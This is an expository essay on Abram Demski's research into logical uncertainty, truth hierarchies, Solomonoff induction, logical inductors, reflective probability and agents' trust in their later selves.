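### The cost of trusting examples

At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Demski and Will Sawin of Princeton investigated whether another prior could do better. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced their result. Suppose a machine's probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the laws just described, and a computation can approximate them in the limit. If the probability of every true Π₁ statement converges to 1, some true Π₂ statements must have arbitrarily low probabilities.

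A change to program Q shows why. On input n, the new Q goes through the successive approximations to the probability of "Q halts on every input", and halts when it finds one after the nth that is below 1/n. Suppose Q ran forever on some input, say 7. Then "Q never halts on input 7" would be a true Π₁ statement with probability 1, so "Q halts on every input" would have probability 0. The approximations would eventually fall below 1/7, and Q would halt on input 7, which contradicts the assumption. So Q must halt on every input. But then, for every n, some approximation after the nth is below 1/n, so the true statement "Q halts on every input" has probability 0.

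This is a serious failure because Bayesian updating can never raise a probability of zero. Even after observing Q halt on many inputs, the machine would still be certain that Q fails to halt on some input.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider the stronger demand that examples count fully on every level of the hierarchy. The probability of "for all x, P(x)" must then equal the limit of the probability that the first n instances all hold. Together with the axioms of arithmetic, this requirement gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. A formula for these probabilities would therefore define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. Without the requirement, limit-computable probabilities exist, and Mercier and colleagues argue that their approach can do no better.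 They find this disappointing because nobody can tell at any finite stage how close the current value is to the final one.

### Good guesses before the proof

The same complaint applies to Demski's 2012 prior. A machine could give every sentence probability 0 and change it to 1 on finding a proof. It would eventually be right about every provable sentence, but would be no help until it found the proof. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues use this example to explain why they wanted more than good behaviour in the limit. They adopted Demski's framework of assigning probabilities directly to logical sentences, and noted that his algorithm was coherent in the limit. Their algorithm also makes good guesses about many statements long before it could prove them.

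"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Each day a separate process publishes more theorems, and traders then buy and sell shares. A trader can use any strategy that a program can compute reasonably fast, meaning that the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if it can gain an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. A "logical inductor" is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

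If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and make 50 cents on each when the proof appeared. The market also constrains the prices of sentences that nobody can prove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B separately. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5. After "A or B" is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining possibility. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would measure only whether a sentence is provable. Valuing shares across all the remaining possibilities lets an unprovable sentence keep a probability above zero, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation still add to 1.

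Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can produce such prices. For any one trader, there are prices at which it would not trade, provided its orders change gradually as prices change. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling might have no such price. The algorithm combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader would not trade.

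The most useful guarantee is that prices come to reflect patterns without waiting for proofs. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms don't prove this in general. Running the program proves "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" for any particular n, but this may take an enormous amount of time. A trader who has noticed the pattern can buy shares in these statements whenever they are cheap and wait for the proofs. Prices that stayed low would give this trader unlimited profits, so the price of the nth statement on day n must approach $1 as n grows, however long the program takes to run. If there is no usable pattern, the prices reflect frequencies, so the probability that a distant digit of π is 7 approaches 10%, provided the digits are hard to predict.

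This answers Demski's question about growing certainty much more fully than the hyperlogic could. But a logical inductor still doesn't become certain of a general statement from its examples. For the slow program, it becomes nearly certain about each new output, but its probability that every output is 0, 1 or 2 settles below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues accepted this limitation, citing Sawin and Demski's result that certainty from examples conflicts with other properties they wanted. They also described the algorithm as impractical because it uses computing time inefficiently, doesn't choose which questions to work on, and may take an extremely long time to reach good probabilities.

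Others later changed Demski's prior. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a version by Sam Eisenstat that learns by ordinary Bayesian updating. The "troll" is someone who chooses the order in which the machine sees proofs, trying to push its probability for an undecided sentence up and down forever. In Eisenstat's version, the generator always has some chance of drawing that sentence or its negation next, which keeps the probability away from 0 and 1.

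This prior also avoids the difficulty that disappointed Mercier and colleagues. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* reports that one can approximate the prior to a chosen accuracy within a particular time, whereas Demski's original is only limit-computable. Mercier and colleagues require every theorem to have probability 1 from the start, but Eisenstat's machine can give a theorem a lower probability until it encounters a proof.

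## Must an AI be able to express every concept, including truth?

Demski wanted a logic without gaps because of an argument about learning. As he restated it in *Truth and AI*, it runs as follows:

1. Given enough computing power and training, an AGI should be able to learn any concept that people can learn.
2. A machine can learn a concept only if it can represent that concept.
3. An AGI must therefore be able to represent every concept that people can learn.

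He called this requirement "expressive completeness". If a design doesn't meet it, the designer should extend the machine's language. But Tarski's theorem means this work never ends. People who study a machine that thinks in a language L can learn what it means for a sentence of L to be true, but the machine can't represent that concept. If they add it to L, the larger language still can't express what it means for its own sentences to be true.

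This sounds like the old argument that Gödel's theorem makes human minds superior to computers. In *SOAR workshop so far* (2010), Demski complained that people often thought he was making that argument. He thought that people and computers were in the same position, and he wanted a theory of which systems can go from L to L+1 and beyond on their own.

### How the liar gets into arithmetic

Tarski's proof uses code numbers to build the liar sentence. Suppose L had a formula that picked out exactly the code numbers of true sentences. Formulas with a blank, such as "_ is even", have code numbers too, so one can fill the blank with the formula's own number. If "_ is even" is number 120, this gives "120 is even". Filling the blank is a mechanical operation on text, so arithmetic can describe it.

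Now take the formula "Filling in formula _ with its own number gives an untrue sentence", and suppose that its number is 5,000. Filling in the blank gives:

"Filling in formula 5,000 with its own number gives an untrue sentence."

The sentence describes itself, so it is true exactly if it is untrue. This is impossible in a language where every sentence is either true or false, so L has no such formula.

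The proof assumes that every sentence has exactly one of two truth values, and most attempts to avoid its conclusion drop that assumption. In his November 2008 message to the everything list, Demski considered three such attempts and complained that each leaves a "reference gap", a truth status that sentences can have but the language can't describe.

Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) lets some sentences have no truth value. At the start, no sentence containing the word "true" has one. Since snow is white, "'Snow is white' is true" becomes true at the next stage, and a sentence calling that one true becomes true at the stage after. The process continues until it reaches a fixed point, where another stage would add nothing. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", never gets a value, because it would need to have one already. "The liar is not true" has no value either,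 because it means the same as the liar, even though it seems to follow from the liar's having no value.

People seem to manage this easily. In an example from Gaifman's *Pointers to Truth* (1992), Jack says, "What I am saying at this very moment is nonsense," and Jill agrees that it is. Jill seems to be right, even though she says the same thing about Jack's remark as he did. Gaifman's solution was to give truth values to particular utterances instead of sentences.

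Revision theories begin with a guess about which sentences are true, then repeatedly recalculate each sentence's truth value. The liar sentence switches between true and false forever, while "This sentence is true" keeps whichever value the guess gave it. Demski objected that the language can't describe either behaviour.

Paraconsistent logics let the liar be both true and false, and drop the rule that a contradiction implies everything. Demski complained that they can't express that a sentence is *only* true. He admitted he knew this subject less well, but the problem is real. One can call a sentence "true and not false", but in the usual versions that description is both true and false of the liar, so it doesn't exclude anything.

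### Nonsense and infinity

In April 2009 Demski tried to fill Kripke's gap by adding a word, "nonsense", for sentences without a truth value. Jill's remark could then be true. But the enlarged language produces new paradoxical sentences, which need a second nonsense predicate, and so on. In *Truth and Nonsense* (17 April), he concluded that this hierarchy grows in the same way as Tarski's, but in larger steps. Kripke's construction already covers many of Tarski's levels, and each nonsense predicate adds about as many more.

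The levels continue past 1, 2, 3 and the other finite numbers, because a further language can describe truth on all the finite levels. Numbering that language requires the ordinals, which continue counting past the whole numbers. Demski wrote A for the first infinite ordinal, followed by A + 1, A + 2 and eventually B. In *Enumerating Infinity* (10 April 2009), he proposed that an ordinal is well defined if some level of the hierarchy can describe it. This is circular, since ordinals number the levels, but he saw a way to use the circularity. A low level can prove that many ordinals are well defined, each of these gives a new level, and the new levels yield still more ordinals.

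Even this process stops somewhere, because all the ordinals the system can describe, taken in order, form another ordinal that it can't describe. On 25 April Demski suggested that the missing ingredient was a truth predicate for the whole system. Two days later he withdrew the suggestion. Such a predicate would belong above every level of the hierarchy, so its number would have to be greater than every ordinal.

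Demski cared about truth partly because he thought a theory of it would also provide a theory of sets. In *Sets and Truth* (10 June 2009), he treated a set as a sentence with a hole in it. The number 2 belongs to the set "_ is an even prime number" because putting 2 in the hole makes a true sentence. Paradoxes about sets then become paradoxes about truth. Under Kripke's theory of truth, the set of all sets that don't contain themselves exists, but the question of whether it contains itself has no answer.

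### Could the universe be uncomputable?

Demski makes the same kind of objection to Solomonoff's prior, because it gives no weight to an uncomputable universe, which people can conceive of. Wei Dai, the owner of the everything list, had already raised a similar problem in *is induction unformalizable?* (Dai, 2005). He imagined aliens who sell sealed boxes that they say can solve the halting problem. Scientists test a sample in every way they can and find nothing wrong with it. People might reasonably come to believe the aliens, but a learner using Solomonoff's prior never could, because no program can do what the box is said to do.

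Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, replied to Demski's message with a more general argument. For any prior P, we can describe an object as "the first object to which P gives a probability below one in a trillion trillion". (Dai used a far smaller probability to make the mismatch clear.) This description is short, so a prior that favours objects with short descriptions should give the object a much higher probability than P does. The description mentions P, so it belongs to a language at most one level above the one that defines P. A prior defined on that level can correct the mistake, but the same argument applies to that prior too. Demski replied that any solution to the standard paradoxes would probably also solve this one.

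Yudkowsky replied that using the prior doesn't require assuming a computable universe. Because the prior covers every computable way of predicting, its predictions can be only a limited amount worse than those of people who believe in uncomputable physics.

The alien box shows how strong this defence is. Suppose the learner is given the box's answers for the first million programs, in order. Another program can work out all these answers if it contains the number of the million that halt. It runs them side by side until that many have stopped, and the others never will. The number takes only 20 bits to write down, so the learner's total surprise over the million answers would be about 20 bits plus the fixed length of the rest of the program.

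Demski granted that no computable approximation to a better prior could decisively beat Solomonoff's. But he wanted a machine that, given enough evidence, could explicitly recognise what the box is. Dai added that this might matter for decisions, since someone may be able to prove that one choice is better than another even if they can't compute the value of either.

Demski made a more everyday case for uncomputable concepts in *The Importance of Uncomputable Models*, a post of 18 June 2009 that he linked to in the discussion the next day. He pointed out that ordinary objects are patterns that return to the same state after small disturbances. A soap bubble evens out dents, and a grasshopper's metabolism keeps it alive. To treat something as an object is to assume that it converges in this way. But deciding whether a computation converges is even harder than deciding whether it halts, and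 the problem would remain unsolvable for a computer with one of Dai's boxes. So people use an uncomputable model of the world whenever they think about objects.

He thought people assume that familiar things will go on converging and seldom ask the hard questions, so he wasn't claiming that they can compute the uncomputable. He thought the weakest point was that in practice people care only whether something converges quickly, which a computer can check. He answered that checking can take more work than reasoning with the abstract concept. This seems a good reason to give a machine the concept of convergence, but it doesn't make an uncomputable universe any more likely, since bubbles and grasshoppers could exist in a computable one.

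### The retraction

By May 2010 Demski was asking whether to give up what he called his "primary thesis for 4 years". At a workshop on SOAR, a long-running project to build a general architecture for intelligent programs, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom told him that researchers more often want a less expressive language, because reasoning in it is faster. Demski still preferred to keep the full language and use rules of thumb to stay within the parts that are easy to reason in. But he also suspected that any system could climb Tarski's hierarchy if it learned about relations and could discover hidden ones as Solomonoff's learner does. If so, AI designers no longer needed to be warned about expressive completeness.

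He retracted the worry in a message to the AGI list that year, and tentatively endorsed OpenCog, NARS and similar systems. A stronger logic makes reasoning faster and some concepts easier to write down, so he expected most AGI systems to notice the benefits and adopt one. Gödel pointed out in 1936 that a stronger system can have enormously shorter proofs of theorems that a weaker one also proves, which supports the claim about faster reasoning. But to adopt a stronger logic for its benefits, the machine has to see them in advance. Demski thought that if the machine couldn't justify the change in its original logic, it might still make the change through its habits of reasoning, or by building a successor.

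### Two learners that miss something

In August 2012 he decided that this was too optimistic. *Truth and AI* contains two examples of what can go wrong.

One is a demon that calculates the learner's probabilities for the next observation and always shows it the least likely one. Suppose the learner treats the data as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and estimates the chance of a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of observations + 2). The estimate starts at 1/2, and the demon breaks the tie by showing a 0. The estimate drops to 1/3, so the demon shows a 1, and the estimate returns to 1/2. If the demon always breaks ties this way, the data will be 010101..., and the learner will keep treating them as coin tosses. A learner that also considered alternating sequences would come to predict this one, but a demon using that learner's probabilities would then break the pattern.

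No learner's hypothesis space can include a correct model of its own demon. If the learner came to believe the model, it would confidently expect a particular observation, and the demon would show it a different one. For a learner that runs on a real computer, the demon is a slightly longer program that takes more time to run, and Solomonoff's ideal learner could learn to predict it. Only the demon for Solomonoff's learner has to be uncomputable.

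Demski used the demon as an example to show that every hypothesis space leaves something out. He argued that Bayesian updating still leads to whichever available model is closest to reality. The closest model is the one with the smallest KL divergence, which is the average extra surprise from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. Against the demon, that model treats the data as random, which is the best the learner can do.

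This reassurance can fail even in simple cases. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two models, one with a 40% chance of heads and one with 60%. Both are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a difference of 100 between heads and tails would be ordinary, and it would make the odds about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for one of the models. The learner would be almost certain of a false model, and if it kept watching, it would eventually become almost certain of the other.

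*Embedded Agency* deals with the same problem in its section on world models. Hutter's AIXI is larger than every world it considers, so the true world can be among its hypotheses. A real agent is smaller than the world that contains it and can't hold a complete model of that world, which would have to include the agent itself. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider it normal for the true hypothesis to be missing from the agent's set.

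In the other example from 2012, a learner uses a hidden Markov model, which explains its observations by assuming that the world moves between a fixed number of hidden states. Such a learner can't match brackets nested arbitrarily deep, because it would need to count the open ones and would eventually run out of states. Demski imagined giving it a memory stack, so that it could push a symbol onto the top and later pop that symbol off and read it. In principle, it could then push a symbol for each opening bracket and pop one for each closing bracket.

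But the learner plans with its own model, so it will push a symbol only if the model predicts some benefit. The benefit comes when it pops the symbol, perhaps much later, and the model can't predict this because it can't keep track of the stack. Demski therefore thought the learner would never discover what the stack was for. He concluded that the 2010 message was wrong, and that reasonable systems may reject obvious improvements "due to lack of imagination".

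He offered this as a likely answer and didn't prove it. A model with enough states could learn that pushing and immediately popping a symbol returns it, and might discover some uses for a shallow stack. The difficulty also depends on how the learner chooses its actions. In 2015 Armand Joulin and Tomas Mikolov trained a neural network with a stack to continue sequences such as "aaabbb", and it succeeded at lengths that weren't in its training data. Their training method adjusted the network's use of the stack according to how accurate its predictions were, so the network didn't have to predict the benefit in advance. Demski had ended *Truth and AI* by suggesting that researchers look for methods of this kind.

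### What higher-order talk means

Demski continued to work on truth, although he had told the AGI list that expressive completeness needn't concern its members. One difficulty, which he noticed in April 2009, was that first-order logic can imitate any logic with mechanical proof rules. If someone using a stronger logic asserts X, a first-order reasoner can take this to mean "X follows from your rules". The first-order reasoner can then accept, in translation, everything the stronger logic proves, so it is hard to say what the extra expressive power is.

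In January 2013 Demski described what he called the problem of meaning. People seem to mean more by "number" and "set" than any first-order rules can capture, yet any rules they follow can be put into first-order form. In *Somewhat Broader Definition of Meaning* (2008), he had tried to tie the meaning of a sentence to a computation that would verify or refute it. Now he suggested that "all sets" is deliberately open-ended and covers every set that anyone might ever conceive of. For example, one can define the whole numbers as the things that belong to every set that contains 0 and, for each number in it, the next number. If "every set" includes sets that nobody has defined yet, a later definition could still exclude unwanted extra numbers.

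Demski saw the main objection: "every set anyone might conceive of" seems to refer to some maximal logic, and no such logic exists. By then he also had a theory of truth that resembled second-order logic, and he declared it a tentative success. But it didn't solve a kind of puzzle he credited to Kripke. Professor X writes on a blackboard that whatever Professor Y is writing is false, while Y writes that whatever X is writing is true. To work out what either professor has asserted, one first has to know what the other has.

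### Almost knowing one's own probabilities

Shortly before Demski wrote those posts, a group at a MIRI workshop in November 2012 had found a different way around Tarski's theorem. As *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains, Paul Christiano proposed replacing truth with probability. A consistent system can have a probability function P that describes itself almost perfectly. Whenever the probability of a sentence φ is strictly between a and b, the system is certain of this:

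if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.

The probabilistic counterpart of the liar sentence is "This sentence has a probability below 30%". If its probability were below 30%, the system would assign 100% to that fact and therefore to the sentence, which is a contradiction. If its probability were above 30%, the system would assign the sentence 0%, which is also a contradiction. So the probability must be exactly 30%. The system doesn't have exact access to this value. It assigns 100% to the value being between 29.99% and 30.01%, and 30% to it being slightly under 30%.

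Demski's complaint from 2008 still applies, since the system can't state its own probabilities exactly, but it can now state them to any desired precision. Christiano and his colleagues proved that such a function exists, but not that anyone can compute it. A reader also pointed out that using the function doesn't guarantee good decisions. Let G be the sentence "G has a probability below 10%", which must have a probability of exactly 10%. An agent can take $5, or make a bet that pays $10 if G is false and so is worth $9 on average. But the rules allow the agent to believe that if it made the bet, G would probably be true. It therefore takes the $5, and since it never bets, it never has to give up that belief.

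### Trusting a later self

The workshop was trying to solve a problem that also affects the 2010 message. A mathematical system can prove that weaker systems are sound, but if it is consistent, it can't prove this about itself or a stronger system. An AI that demanded such a proof before changing its own reasoning could therefore only move to weaker logics, whereas Demski had expected machines to move to stronger ones.

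His recent work is about when an agent will leave itself unchanged. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description from November 2024, he called self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

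In one version of the theory, an agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. The short proof that this version tiles assumes that only an agent's outward behaviour affects how well it does. Any plan that involves self-modification can then be matched by one that produces the same behaviour without self-modification, so the agent never has a reason to prefer modifying itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because no realistic agent can work out everything in advance. They wanted an agent to be able to trust a later self whose decisions it can't predict.

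The other version chooses one action at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that it will press green the other time, red is the better choice, and it may end up with $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself. The simplest proof for this version assumes that such cases don't arise, an assumption that Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable" and then replace with narrower ones. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a later paper that tries to relax the requirements, the theorem still depends on the agent knowing every logical truth.

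These results don't solve the problem from 2012. The problem with the learner that doesn't use its memory stack is that it also wouldn't choose to modify itself. An agent could satisfy a tiling theorem and keep its blind spots along with its good qualities.

In his latest project, Demski approaches the question by modelling human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asking when one should trust the other, according to *Abram Demski*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Garrabrant and colleagues had already proved that a logical inductor trusts its own future probabilities, meaning that if it supposes it will later consider a sentence likely, it considers the sentence likely on that supposition now. This guarantee does not extend to a different inductor, which may have started with different traders and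 seen different evidence.
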